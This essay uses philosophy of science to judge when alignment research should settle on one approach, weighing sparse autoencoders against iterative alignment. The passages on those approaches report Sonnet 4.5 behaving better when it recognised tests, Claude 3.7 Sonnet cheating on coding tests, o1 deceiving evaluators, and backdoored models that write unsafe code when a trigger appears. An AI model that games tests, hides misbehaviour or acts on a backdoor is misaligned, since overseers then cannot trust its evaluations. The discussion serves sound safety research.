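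The philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, from pursuing it, which only means thinking it worth more work, such as stating it precisely, applying it to new cases and testing its consequences. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, point out that scientists can sensibly pursue ideas they know to be false. Physicists still explore the Ising model, for example, although it is a deliberately distorted model of magnets. Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding Scientific Disagreement*, warns that loose talk of "theory choice" can hide whether scientists are arguing about accepting a theory or pursuing it.

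Accepting a theory and choosing to pursue it call for different standards. Analogies and rules of thumb are weak reasons to believe a theory, but Duerr and Fischer think they are reasonable guides to what to try next, when there may be no evidence yet. Two rival theories can also both be worth pursuing, but a field looking for the best account can't comfortably accept both.

John Wentworth described a similar standard for alignment grants in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, his advice to newcomers. He and Evan Hubinger, who evaluated grant applications, had very different views of what mattered most. They guessed that they would rank applications differently but mostly agree on which ones deserved any money. A project qualified if it would be valuable on some plausible view of the problem, even if the evaluator thought that view was probably wrong. The two never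 tested their guess, and Wentworth's reasoning depended on money being plentiful at the time.

Laudan proposed the stricter rule that it is rational to pursue a research tradition if its theories have been getting better at solving problems faster than those of any rival, according to *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (von Eckardt, 1990), which criticises the rule. The rule is hard to apply in alignment because researchers disagree about which problems count. And if everybody followed it, they would all join the leading tradition, which is the outcome Kitcher's philosopher-monarch wanted to avoid.

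### Kuhn's criteria and Lakatos's test

In an essay published in 1977, Kuhn listed five features that scientists look for in a theory:

- accuracy, meaning that its consequences match observations
- consistency, both internally and with other accepted theories
- scope, meaning that it explains more than the facts it was designed for
- simplicity
- fruitfulness, meaning that it leads researchers to new findings

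Kuhn did not think these criteria could settle a dispute by themselves. Copernicus's sun-centred system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's and conflicted with the physics of the day, but it was simpler in some respects. Two astronomers who cared about all five criteria could weigh them differently and choose different systems. Kuhn thought science needed this room for disagreement, so that some people would work on a new theory for long enough to test it.

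In alignment, fruitfulness is the easiest of these criteria to misread. Kuhn used the word to mean finding new phenomena or connections, and researchers can publish hundreds of papers on an agenda without finding many of either.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos judged whole research programmes instead of single theories. A programme has a core that its members refuse to give up and a set of surrounding assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. It is progressive if the adjustments lead to predictions of new facts and some of these predictions turn out to be true. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's programme to predict that a comet would return around 1758, and it did. A programme is degenerating if its members only explain results after the fact.

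Lakatos did not say when to abandon a degenerating research programme, because some recover. Paul Feyerabend objected that a standard without a time limit rules nothing out. A funder who adopted Lakatos's test would still need a rule for when to stop funding a programme.

### Five tests for an alignment approach

Kuhn's and Lakatos's standards are too general to settle disagreements between alignment researchers, so the tests below restate them as checkable results.

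| Test | A pass | A fail |
|---|---|---|
| New predictions | Its researchers say in advance that a model will do something rivals think unlikely, and it does | They explain the behaviour afterwards, or the rivals expected it too |
| Reproduction | Outsiders get the same result from the published description, on models they chose themselves | Only the original team gets the result, or outsiders need its unwritten help |
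| Simple baselines | It beats the cheapest alternatives on a task set in advance, with the same data and computing power | It beats only weak alternatives, or its researchers picked the task after seeing the results |
| Planted faults | Investigators who don't know which models have faults find them, and clear the others | They miss the faults, or raise as many alarms about good models as about bad ones |
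| Next generation | It works about as well on a newer, more capable model without a redesign | Researchers have to rebuild it each time, or it gets worse as models improve |

The prediction has to be risky. Timaeus, for example, assumes that sudden transitions occur in training. If its researchers forecast only that an ability will improve with training, almost any theory would imply the same. But if they correctly forecast the stage at which a particular ability would appear, when researchers using other theories expected gradual change, that would count in their theory's favour.

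Outside researchers who reproduce a result on the original model rule out simple mistakes. They learn more by choosing a different model themselves, because some findings may depend on quirks of the original. Outside replication is harder when only one group works on an agenda. An independent mathematician can similarly check a proof, but that doesn't show that the theorem describes real networks.

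The task should be chosen in advance, because researchers who try many tasks will eventually beat the baseline on one by luck. If a useless method has a 5 percent chance of appearing to beat the baseline on each task, a team that tries 20 independent tasks has a 64 percent chance of appearing to succeed at least once. Ideally a rival would choose the task. The baseline should be the simplest method a sensible engineer would try, such as asking the model directly or training a small classifier on examples.

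In a blind trial, one team trains hidden faults into some models and a second team looks for them. The trial needs enough models to make success by guessing unlikely. If the investigators tossed a coin for each of ten models, they would get at least eight right about 5 percent of the time and at least nine right about 1 percent. Requiring them to describe the fault makes lucky guesses much rarer. But a planted fault may be easier to find than one that developed during ordinary training, so a pass shows only that the method can find faults like the planted ones.

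False alarms matter more once a method is in routine use. Suppose a method catches 90 percent of faulty models and wrongly flags 5 percent of good ones. That would look impressive in a trial where half the models are faulty. But if only one model in a hundred is faulty, about 85 percent of the method's alarms will be false.

An approach can deserve some support without passing all five tests. A theory group with no tool yet can't enter a blind trial, which is a reason to withhold acceptance but not to close the group. Researchers also have to say which kind of alignment they are claiming, because a training method can beat every baseline at making models follow instructions and still leave open whether a much more capable system would try to escape human control.

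### What success on weaker systems can show

Alignment researchers who worry about takeover can't yet test their methods on the systems they worry about, the way engineers can test a bridge design by building the bridge and loading it. They also may not want to risk a failed first attempt. Tests on current models therefore provide partial evidence, and a small calculation shows why the value of that evidence varies.

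Suppose an observer considers two views of a method equally likely. On the first, the method works on systems of any ability and has a 95 percent chance of passing a certain test on a current model. On the second, it fails once systems are capable enough to get around it, but it still has an 80 percent chance of passing the test today. A pass is likely on either view, so it hardly changes the odds.

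| Result | Confidence in the optimistic view if pessimists expect an 80% chance of a pass | If they expect a 40% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 50% | 50% |
| One pass | 54% | 70% |
| Three independent passes | 63% | 93% |
| One failure | 20% | 8% |

With the easier test, a single failure changes an observer's confidence much more than three passes do. Failure on weak systems is strong evidence against a method, whereas success may only mean that almost any method would have passed. The most useful tests are those that a method's critics expect it to fail, so before an experiment, researchers could ask critics to name the task and the present-day model on which they think the method will fail.

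Duerr and Fischer describe a similar way of choosing experiments in physics. Before 2012, physicists could justify searching for the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider because either finding it or ruling it out would have taught them a great deal.

The strictest pessimists may decline to name any test, because they would expect a capable system to behave well during testing whether or not the method worked. Blind trials partly address this objection by letting investigators check whether a method exposes a model deliberately trained to hide its aims. But the researchers who trained the model determined how well it would hide them, and a more capable system might hide its aims better.

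Success across several generations of models is stronger evidence than repeated success on a single generation, especially if each new model is more capable in the way that critics think will break the method. It still isn't conclusive, because if the danger begins at some threshold of ability, a method could pass every test below that threshold and fail above it.

### Explaining an approach or producing results

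Alignment researchers disagree about how a field gets from many approaches to one. Wentworth told newcomers that, because the field has no shared frames, they will have to spend a lot of effort explaining their frames, tools, agenda and strategy. He called such discussion "a necessary step to spreading ideas and eventually creating a paradigm". He wanted people to set out the intuitions behind their choices, with plenty of examples, and to read enough of other researchers' work to know which frames they don't understand. He added that independent researchers need to explain themselves to get grants and useful criticism.

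Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, called this advice misguided. On his reading of Kuhn, researchers with different frames converge when one of them solves a problem they all already consider important, and the solution shows that part of that person's frame is right. They don't converge by talking until they settle on a weighted average of their views. Kwa therefore advised researchers to talk to others mainly to learn which problems those people care about, and then to solve those problems using their own frames. He suggested looking for problems that all the main camps recognise, including the camps around Soares and Christiano.

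Franklin won electricians over by explaining the Leyden jar, which supports Kwa. But the electricians already agreed that the jar needed explaining. Alignment researchers have no such agreement about which problems need solving, and a problem that every camp recognises may be one of the easier ones, or may matter little to any of them.

Explaining their views to each other can help research camps find a shared problem. Two camps might discover, for example, that both would be impressed by a method that finds planted deception in a model neither of them trained, even though they expect different methods to succeed. Kwa accepted something like this in a later addition to his argument, writing that researchers need to develop their frames before they can use them to solve other people's problems.

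Laudan's distinction narrows the disagreement. A clear account of why an idea might work can justify a grant to pursue it, but Kwa is right that asking other people to give up their own ideas requires results.

### How shared results can mislead a field

Even good results can push a community to settle too soon. In computer simulations, Zollman (2007) found that a community of scientists is sometimes more reliable when its members know less about one another's experiments.

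In a medical version of the model, doctors choose between an old drug that works half the time and a new one that works 50.1 percent of the time. They don't know whether the new drug's true rate is 50.1 or 49.9 percent. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients whichever drug she currently thinks is better. She then updates her belief using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with. Only doctors who use the new drug produce evidence about it. If unlucky results lead them all to go back to the old drug, they get no more evidence about the new one and never discover their mistake.

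Zollman compared doctors who all saw one another's results with doctors arranged in a ring, who each saw only their two neighbours' results. The fully connected group agreed sooner but was more often wrong, because one unlucky batch of results could discourage everyone at once. In the ring, a few doctors kept using the new drug long enough to show the others that it was better.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, ran the model over a wider range of conditions and found that sharing less helped only when learning was hard. With ten doctors, the benefit shrank to less than 2 percentage points when the new drug worked 51 percent of the time and disappeared at 52.5 percent. It was largest when there were few doctors and each collected little data.

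The smaller the difference between the drugs, the more likely a doctor is to be misled by the results. If the new drug's true rate is 50.1 percent, a doctor who gives it to 1,000 patients has about a 46 percent chance of seeing fewer than 500 successes, which makes it look worse than the old one. If the true rate is 52.5 percent, the chance is about 5 percent, and it falls below one in a million when ten such doctors pool their results.

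Limiting communication between doctors can also make them much slower to reach the right answer. For a group of 100, with the new drug working 50.1 percent of the time, Rosenstock and colleagues found that the fully connected group reached the right answer in 99.12 percent of runs, after 20 rounds on average. The ring reached it in every run but took 1,977 rounds.

Parts of alignment may be in the range where Zollman's effect appears, because some agendas have a handful of people and produce few decisive experiments in a year. But nobody knows whether the rival approaches are nearly equal, and Rosenstock and colleagues doubt that anyone can tell which real communities the model fits. They also point to other models in which sharing more is better, including one where researchers sometimes try the option they think is worse and another where some members try to sway everyone else towards their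 own view. The second may be relevant to alignment, where companies study their own products.

Rosenstock and colleagues recommend other ways to avoid settling too soon while still letting everyone see all the results. Some researchers can keep working on an option that looks worse, and the community can set a minimum amount of data for accepting or rejecting a theory. An alignment funder could publish everything and still pay a group to continue with an approach after a year of poor results. This support needs a limit, because Zollman found in a later version of the model that scientists who were both stubborn and poorly informed might never agree.

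### When to stop funding a rival

Richard Nelson was an economist at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he recommended that developers run competing projects in parallel during the early, cheaper stages of development. This was most worthwhile when the developer wanted a large advance, had little idea which design was best, and could build prototypes for a small part of the total cost.

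*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) describes an example from Nelson's 1961 paper on parallel R&D. The Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million, and testing shows after 20 months whether the design is good or poor. Each design has a 40 percent chance of being good. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months, and a poor one needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force builds several prototypes at once, continues with a good one if it has one, and stops the rest. Nelson valued each month of delay at $1 million.

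| Prototypes built at once | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| 2 | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| 3 | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| 4 | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |
| 5 | $103.9 million | 42.3 months | $146.2 million |

Three prototypes are best. Building two even costs less in total than building one, because the second often saves the Air Force from finishing a poor design.

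Scherer objected that Nelson had ignored the option of building prototypes one after another. If the Air Force drops a poor design and tries another, building at most three prototypes, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million but the expected time rises to 65.7 months. This is cheaper overall than any of the parallel strategies if a month's delay costs less than about half a million dollars.

In Nelson's example the rivals end when their prototypes have been through testing, because nothing more they reveal could change the choice. That suggests a general rule for research. A funder should keep a rival while what it may still reveal is worth more than its staff would add elsewhere, or

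*q* × *G* > *S*

Here *q* is the chance that the next stage of work on the rival changes the field's choice, *G* is how much the field would gain by switching, and *S* is what the same people would contribute by working on the leading approach instead.

Suppose a rival agenda has six researchers, and there is a 4 percent chance that their work over the next year will show that the field should switch to their approach. If switching would raise the field's chance of success by 30 percentage points, keeping them on the rival agenda raises that chance by an average of 0.04 × 30, or 1.2 points. In the earlier example of agendas A and B, adding six people to the 100 already on A raises A's chance of success by only about 0.4 points. The rival is therefore worth keeping until the chance that its work changes the field's choice falls to about 1.3 percent.

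This rule can favour keeping a rival that most people think will fail. It can also favour closing a promising one if the leading approach has so few people that six more would help it a great deal, or if no result from the rival would change the field's choice. The rule doesn't count money already spent, but it should count the cost of starting again. Researchers who leave take unwritten knowledge with them, so a funder who might need the approach later should be slower to close it. Cutting the group until it is too small to produce results is a bad compromise, because the funder keeps paying while *q* is almost zero.

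The rule also depends on good tests. Nelson assumed that testing a prototype would show without error whether a design is good. If the test misjudged one design in five, the best number of prototypes in his example would fall from three to two, and two would cost only $1.5 million less than one, after counting delay. Running several approaches gives little help in choosing between them when nobody can tell which has done better. Rivals may still be worth having as insurance, especially in alignment, where the leading approach may fail outright instead of merely costing more. But a reliable blind trial would make every rival more informative, so some of the money available for another small agenda may do more good if spent on tests.

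*q* and *G* are guesses, and people who work on the leading approach will tend to guess lower than people who work on the rival. Funders can limit this disagreement by asking both sides, before each grant, which results would change the decision. If the rival's staff can't name such a result that they could produce within a few years, *q* is probably small.

### Adding staff, setting a default and ending rivals

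Consolidation usually happens in steps. A field can add people to an approach, make it the default method, or end work on its rivals. These steps need different amounts of evidence because a mistake does more harm at some steps than at others.

A step toward consolidating around an approach brings a gain *G* if the approach is right and a loss *L* if it is wrong. The step is worthwhile when the probability that the approach is right exceeds *L* / (*L* + *G*). The losses below are invented to illustrate how quickly this threshold rises with *L*.

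| Step | Loss if wrong, compared with the gain if right | Confidence needed | Evidence that might supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add staff | A quarter | 20% | One risky prediction that came true, or a clear account of why the approach might work |
| Make it the default | Twice | 67% | Outside reproduction, wins over simple baselines and good results in blind trials on current models |
| End the rivals | Nineteen times | 95% | All of these over several generations of models, on tests that critics expected it to fail |

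Adding staff is the easiest step to reverse. A funder who hires five people for an approach that fails has lost their time, though some of what they learned may be useful elsewhere. Adding staff is pursuit in Laudan's sense, so weak evidence can justify it, and several rival approaches can qualify at once.

A flawed method does more harm once it becomes the default, because other people build on it and stop checking it. AI companies can't wait for evidence that a method should be the default, since they have to train and release their models somehow. A method can therefore become standard because it was ready first, and its wide use isn't evidence that it will work on more capable systems. Companies could treat such a default as provisional and state in advance which results would make them withdraw it, such as the method missing a planted fault that an earlier version caught.

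Ending work on rival paradigms requires the most evidence because it also stops the research that could show the decision was wrong. In Zollman's model, once the doctors had all gone back to the old drug, they had no way to learn that they were wrong. A field that keeps two or three small rivals alongside its default can still discover such a mistake.

Funders add staff and AI companies set defaults, but the last step, ending rival agendas, may happen without anyone deciding on it. They often end because their grants expire one at a time, their best people take jobs on the leading approach, and newcomers find no mentors. A funder trying only to strengthen one agenda can close another by hiring the two people who kept it going. Before making a large grant, the funder could check where the new staff would come from and apply the stopping rule to the groups that would lose them.

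## Has any current approach met that standard?

Two approaches have attracted enough people and produced enough evidence to judge, and neither has passed all five tests. One is the sparse autoencoder, a tool that much of the interpretability community worked on in 2024. The other is iterative alignment, the largest agenda, in which developers adjust each model until it behaves as intended.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

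A language model represents each word, or part of a word, as a long list of numbers called activations, which changes from layer to layer. Researchers can record these numbers but can't interpret them directly, because each one usually helps represent many unrelated concepts. They hope the model stores each concept as a direction, meaning a particular combination of the numbers, and that only a few directions matter at any moment.

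A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to find these directions. It turns the activations *x* into a much longer list *f*, in which most entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild *x* from *f*:

*f* = σ(*Wx* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Vf* + *d*

The function σ sets small values to zero, and *W*, *V*, *b* and *d* are numbers that the SAE learns. Training makes the following total as small as possible:

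‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + γ × (number of non-zero entries in *f*)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty for each nonzero entry of *f*. A larger γ makes *f* sparser and the reconstruction worse. The entries of *f* are called latents, and an SAE may have more than 100,000 of them.

Researchers then look at the passages of text that activate a latent most strongly, and often ask a language model to describe what the passages have in common. To check the description, they have the language model use it to predict how strongly other passages will activate the latent. One latent that Google DeepMind examined seemed to activate on question marks.

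### Why researchers gathered around the method

Many teams took up the method after the first reports of readable latents in autumn 2023. In April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team was mainly trying to scale SAEs to larger models and do more basic science on them. Some early results were good. In *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, a single latent for anger worked better than an existing steering vector, a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The team's results for weddings were more mixed.

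Nobody knows the true list of concepts inside a language model, so researchers couldn't check whether an SAE had found them. Instead, they measured the reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity. This probably helped the subfield grow, since any team could train an SAE on a public model and try to reduce the error. But a better reconstruction doesn't show that the latents are useful. Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's team, said in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that this was why he hadn't learned much in the first half of 2024.

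### The comparison with simple baselines

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the DeepMind team tried SAEs on the practical task of detecting whether a user's prompt had harmful intent. Some prompts included a jailbreak, a piece of text meant to get round a model's safeguards. Others looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

The simple alternative was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples, adds up the results and flags the prompt if the total is high. The SAE version worked the same way but used only one or a few latents. Smith and colleagues expected it to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe with many weights can pick up incidental patterns in its training data, and a classifier with a few meaningful latents should be less likely to.

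The classifiers were trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks they hadn't seen. Each classifier's score is the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A single SAE latent could not fit the training examples. About 20 latents could, and they did well on familiar kinds of prompt, but they did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

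Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. The probe's score dropped by only about 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, to roughly 0.95. The SAE was therefore discarding information that mattered for the task.

The experiment covered one task on one model, Gemma 2, and because the probe scored 0.999, SAEs could hardly have beaten it. Smith and colleagues also suggested that harmful intent may be too fuzzy to consist of a few simple concepts, in which case even an ideal SAE might fail. They did not think the result alone justified a change of direction.

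Other studies reached similar conclusions. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE classifiers with simple ones on many datasets. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same team reported that SAEs did not consistently do better even under difficult conditions, and that its results were substantially more negative than its earlier ones. Two of its members, including Nanda, also worked on the DeepMind study, so the team's findings were not wholly independent of that study. According to Smith and colleagues, however, separate teams had found similar problems when they used SAEs to steer models or remove knowledge from them. Anthropic, by contrast, found that SAEs had a slight advantage in detecting biological misuse.

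SAEs did help the team find a flaw in the data. The latent for question marks separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones very well because all the questions were in the harmless set. A classifier could have scored well by looking for question marks. The team cleaned the data, which probably helped the linear probe too. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could expose the same sort of problem.

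Smith and colleagues then lowered the priority of basic research on SAEs. They kept the method as a tool and thought its limitations were worth some further study, but they guessed that the field had over-invested in it.

### The pragmatic programme and its critics

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* set out a wider change of direction for the team, which had given up the aim of reverse-engineering whole networks. The team now recommends that researchers pick a goal that matters for the safety of very capable AI, then find a task on today's models that measures progress towards it. They should try the simplest methods first and invent new ones only if those fail. The team still welcomes curiosity-driven work, but aims to stop after about two weeks and look for a task that tests whether the findings are real. Arb Research's entry on *Pragmatic interpretability*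 (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff work this way.

The team's main example came from Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour on the usual alignment tests fell to 0 percent because it had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers took the model's activations on two prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user, and subtracted the difference between them, a single vector, from the model's activations. Misbehaviour rose to about 8 percent. SAEs did no better than this simple vector.

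Nanda drew the distinction that best explains the record so far. Linear probes and steering vectors do better than SAEs if researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. If they don't know what is going on inside a model, SAEs are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of.

Researchers elsewhere are still pursuing the larger aim. Leo Gao of OpenAI argued in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that people had dismissed it too early. He pointed to progress in finding simpler circuits, the small parts of a network that together produce a behaviour, and argued that full understanding makes it much easier to work out what is really going on. His case doesn't depend on SAEs, so their failures don't refute it.

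A reader's comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* went further, arguing that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin, for example, could not have done so. This is a fair warning against judging all research by two-week tests, but it leaves out the researchers who followed their curiosity and found nothing, and a funder can't tell them from Newton beforehand.

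*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford defence of the field, gives cases in which interpretability improved AI systems, including a 2013 method that led to a better image classifier. None of its examples uses an SAE.

In February 2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov) cast doubt on whether SAEs find real concepts at all. The researchers tested SAEs on artificial data built from features they had chosen themselves. Three of four leading types of SAE recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features while still explaining about 71 percent of the variation in the data. An SAE can therefore reconstruct data well even when most of its features are wrong.

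They also tested real activations, using SAEs in which they had fixed some of the parts at random values.

| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| How well people or models can describe the latents | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Classifying text with a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing the model's behaviour by editing latents | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The partly random SAEs still learned something, since only their directions or their activation patterns were random. But if they score this well, the usual scores can't show that a trained SAE has found the model's own concepts. The study didn't test whether investigators can use SAEs to discover surprising behaviour, the use Nanda still recommends.

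### The case for iterative alignment

The best argument for iterative alignment is that it has kept working while models have become far more capable. Jan Leike of Anthropic wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that this was not obvious in advance. Some researchers expected heavy reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, to produce agents that pursue their own goals and deceive people. The first models trained this way gave some grounds for worry, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tests and OpenAI's o1 often deceived people in evaluations. Leike still thinks alignment looks increasingly solvable.

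*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written rules. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, says that most current models are fairly well aligned.

On this view, nobody has to solve the whole problem at once. If developers can align a system slightly more capable than people, it can help them align the next one, and so on. People have often made things work before anyone could explain why. Cooks preserved food in sealed containers about 50 years before germ theory, and steam engines came about a century before thermodynamics.

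Critics answer, first, that the inventors of those technologies could survive their mistakes. As one put it, an explosion in Alfred Nobel's laboratory killed five people, whereas a failed experiment with a superintelligent system might kill everyone. Second, they argue that developers correct the problems they can see, so training may teach a model to make mistakes they won't notice. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* argues that training on human approval does this even in weak models, because people systematically overlook some errors.

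Sonnet 4.5 shows how this could mislead researchers. Suppose the true rate of misbehaviour stays at 8 percent over four generations of models, but the share of tests that the models recognise as tests rises from 0 to 50, 90 and 100 percent. If the models always behave well in tests they recognise, the measured rate falls from 8 percent to 4, 0.8 and 0. Developers would see steady progress although the models' true behaviour had not improved. Anthropic's researchers caught the problem in Sonnet 4.5, so the gap between measured and true behaviour can sometimes be detected. But they only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so its true rate might be higher than 8 percent.

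Even the optimists don't claim to have solved alignment. "Just because a problem is solvable, this doesn't mean it's solved," Leike told Transformer in *No, alignment isn't solved*. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* argues that alignment is improving too slowly for the higher stakes of more capable models. In 2026 OpenAI published a call for extreme caution, which warned that the next few years may bring jumps in capability at least as large as recent ones.

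### Who is working on superintelligence?

Nguyen and Barnett wrote in *PSA* (June 2026) that almost nobody was working on alignment, which they defined as making sure that superintelligent systems share human values or follow human instructions. The exceptions they listed were ARC, probably Sequent (now Resolution), parts of Google DeepMind and some scattered individuals. They placed most other safety researchers in indirect work, such as measuring dangerous capabilities or controlling models that might be misaligned.

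They later called their original title unnecessarily provocative and narrowed it to people working "directly" on superintelligence. They also said they were neutral on whether the situation was bad and that neither of them worked on alignment.

The longest reply to *PSA* estimated that a few hundred people do direct alignment work. The writer counted research on supervising models, how training generalises, interpretability and finding bad behaviour, because many of its lessons should still apply to more powerful systems. The writer also admired ARC's theoretical work and saw a real chance that other methods would fail. The two sides therefore agree on much of what people are doing, but disagree about whether success with current systems will carry over to more powerful ones. Each side's count of people doing direct alignment work depends on its answer.

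The label is also inconsistent in borderline cases. Another reader asked why ARC's ambitious attempt to explain neural networks should count when other interpretability research did not. A third separated two goals that the post had combined, finding a method that works for AI of any ability and finding one that works for the earliest superintelligent systems, which could then help align their successors. The strongest case for iterative alignment depends on the second goal, which may be much easier.

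Resolution argues that the AI companies' experimental programmes are unlikely to give good reason to expect success before anyone trains a superintelligent system. It says the companies mostly fix problems after they appear, without learning when a fix will fail. It also argues that their safety research has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental.

Resolution aims for a theory that explains why good behaviour in training should continue elsewhere. One example is a proof that a training procedure becomes safe enough given sufficient time and data. Such proofs exist for some simple learning methods. None exist for neural networks, and Resolution doesn't aim to produce one. It plans to prove results under simplifying assumptions, then bring real training closer to those assumptions.

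Resolution is raising money for an alternative to the companies' work, so it has an interest in this criticism. It also acknowledges that it knows of no approach that is highly likely to succeed alone. But its narrower claim is hard to dispute, because the companies have published no argument that would let an outsider predict where their methods stop working. A method can work without anyone having a good reason to expect it to, but finding out by trying it would be dangerous.

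ARC's director estimates only a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, though he has every reason to stress their weaknesses. He thinks developers could also fail by using sound methods badly. These are personal guesses, but they suggest that even a critic would not abandon iterative alignment, and that a supporter should still want an alternative.

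### How the candidates score

| Test | Sparse autoencoders | Iterative alignment |
|---|---|---|
| New predictions | Failed: researchers predicted better results on unfamiliar prompts and got worse ones | Partly passed: optimists expected it to survive reinforcement learning, but few made precise forecasts |
| Reproduction | Passed: separate groups have trained SAEs on different models and found latents they could describe | Passed for the basic methods; outsiders can't repeat the companies' latest training |
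| Simple baselines | Failed where researchers already know the concept; unsettled where they don't | Not properly faced |
| Planted faults | Partly passed: SAEs helped investigators find a goal planted in one model | Failed an early version |
| Next generation | Partly passed: SAEs can be trained on the largest models, but did not beat a simple vector on Sonnet 4.5 | Partly passed: scores improve, but models recognise tests and the methods keep changing |

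The planted-fault result for SAEs comes from a trial in which Anthropic researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked investigators who didn't know the goal to find it. This is the right kind of test, but it used only one model, so it couldn't measure how often investigators would wrongly suspect a model without one. One of the researchers who ran the trial later said that semantic search, which finds text by its meaning, was a good baseline for the same task.

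The equivalent test for a training method is whether it removes a fault that someone else planted. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained models to write unsafe code when the prompt contained a certain trigger, and found that standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A planted fault may be harder to remove than one that arises by accident, and training methods have changed since then.

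Iterative alignment lacks a baseline, which would be an equally able model whose developers put much less effort into alignment. One critic claimed that recent hacking incidents occurred at roughly similar rates in different companies' models, although the companies' methods and investment differ a lot. If that is right, the extra effort did little to prevent this kind of failure. But the critic gave no figures, and companies also differ in how they test and monitor their models.

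On this record, some researchers should work on SAEs, but SAEs should not be the default method in interpretability. Iterative alignment is already the default, and its results justify continuing to use it on current models. The record does not support ending work on alternatives to either approach.

### Experiments that could change minds

Researchers who still use SAEs and those who have moved on disagree mainly about discovery. They could settle much of this by extending the hidden-goal trial. One team would plant different faults in some models and leave others alone, and three groups of investigators would then examine them all. The first group would use trained SAEs, the second would use partly random SAEs like those of Korznikov and colleagues, and the third would use only simple tools, such as prompting and semantic search. The investigators using SAEs would not know which kind they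 had.

If the group with trained SAEs found more faults in the same time, with no more false alarms, that would justify returning some staff to the method. If the group with partly random SAEs did as well, the discoveries would be due more to the investigators than to the features. The trial would need to be fairly large, because with only ten faulty models per group, there is about a one in eight chance that a method that finds 70 percent of faults would do no better than one that finds 40 percent.

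A better test of full reverse-engineering is whether researchers can use a circuit to predict what a model will do on inputs nobody has tried, or after they edit a particular part of the network. Google DeepMind accepts such predictions as evidence, so both camps could agree on the task beforehand.

Testing iterative alignment requires keeping the method fixed. A company could settle on its alignment training with one generation of models, then apply the same training, with no new corrections, to a more capable model that it doesn't release. Critics would choose the tests, and both they and the company's researchers would publish their forecasts beforehand. The researchers would also reduce each model's awareness of being tested, as Anthropic's researchers did with Sonnet 4.5.

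The researchers would need to check the step that reduces awareness separately, since altering a model's activations might itself cause misbehaviour. They could subtract a random vector of the same size to see how much of the change comes from the disturbance alone. With a thousand test scenarios, they could usually measure a rate near 8 percent to within about two percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a fall to 4 percent.

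If the corrected rate kept falling over several generations, pessimists who had forecast a rise should become less pessimistic. If it stayed level or rose while the ordinary scores improved, the main evidence for iterative alignment would become much weaker, and companies would have a reason to move staff to other approaches before training the next model. A fall would not persuade someone who thinks the danger begins only when a system can defeat every check. To make progress with that person, the researchers would need to agree on what the ability to defeat a check looks like in a weaker system, and then deliberately give a weaker system that ability.

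## What happened when other fields narrowed early or late?

Nobody has run those experiments on alignment methods yet, but other fields have had to decide when to stop backing several approaches at once. Historians can examine the evidence those fields had at the time and what they gave up.

### Separating uranium

A uranium bomb needs uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium. The rest is nearly all uranium-238, which behaves the same chemically, so engineers have to separate the two by their slight difference in weight. In 1942 the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, was considering three ways to do this. A fourth route avoided separation by making a different bomb material, plutonium, in a nuclear reactor. The US Navy was also working on its own separation method.

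| Method | How it works | What became of it | Cost to the end of 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge | Spins uranium gas so that the heavier isotope collects at the edge | Lost its place in the production plans in November 1942 | Not comparable: it never had a production plant |
| Gaseous diffusion | Pushes the gas through a barrier with millions of tiny holes, which lighter molecules pass more readily | Became the middle stage | $512 million |
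| Electromagnetic | Bends a beam of charged atoms with a magnet; the lighter ones turn more tightly | Became the final stage | $478 million |
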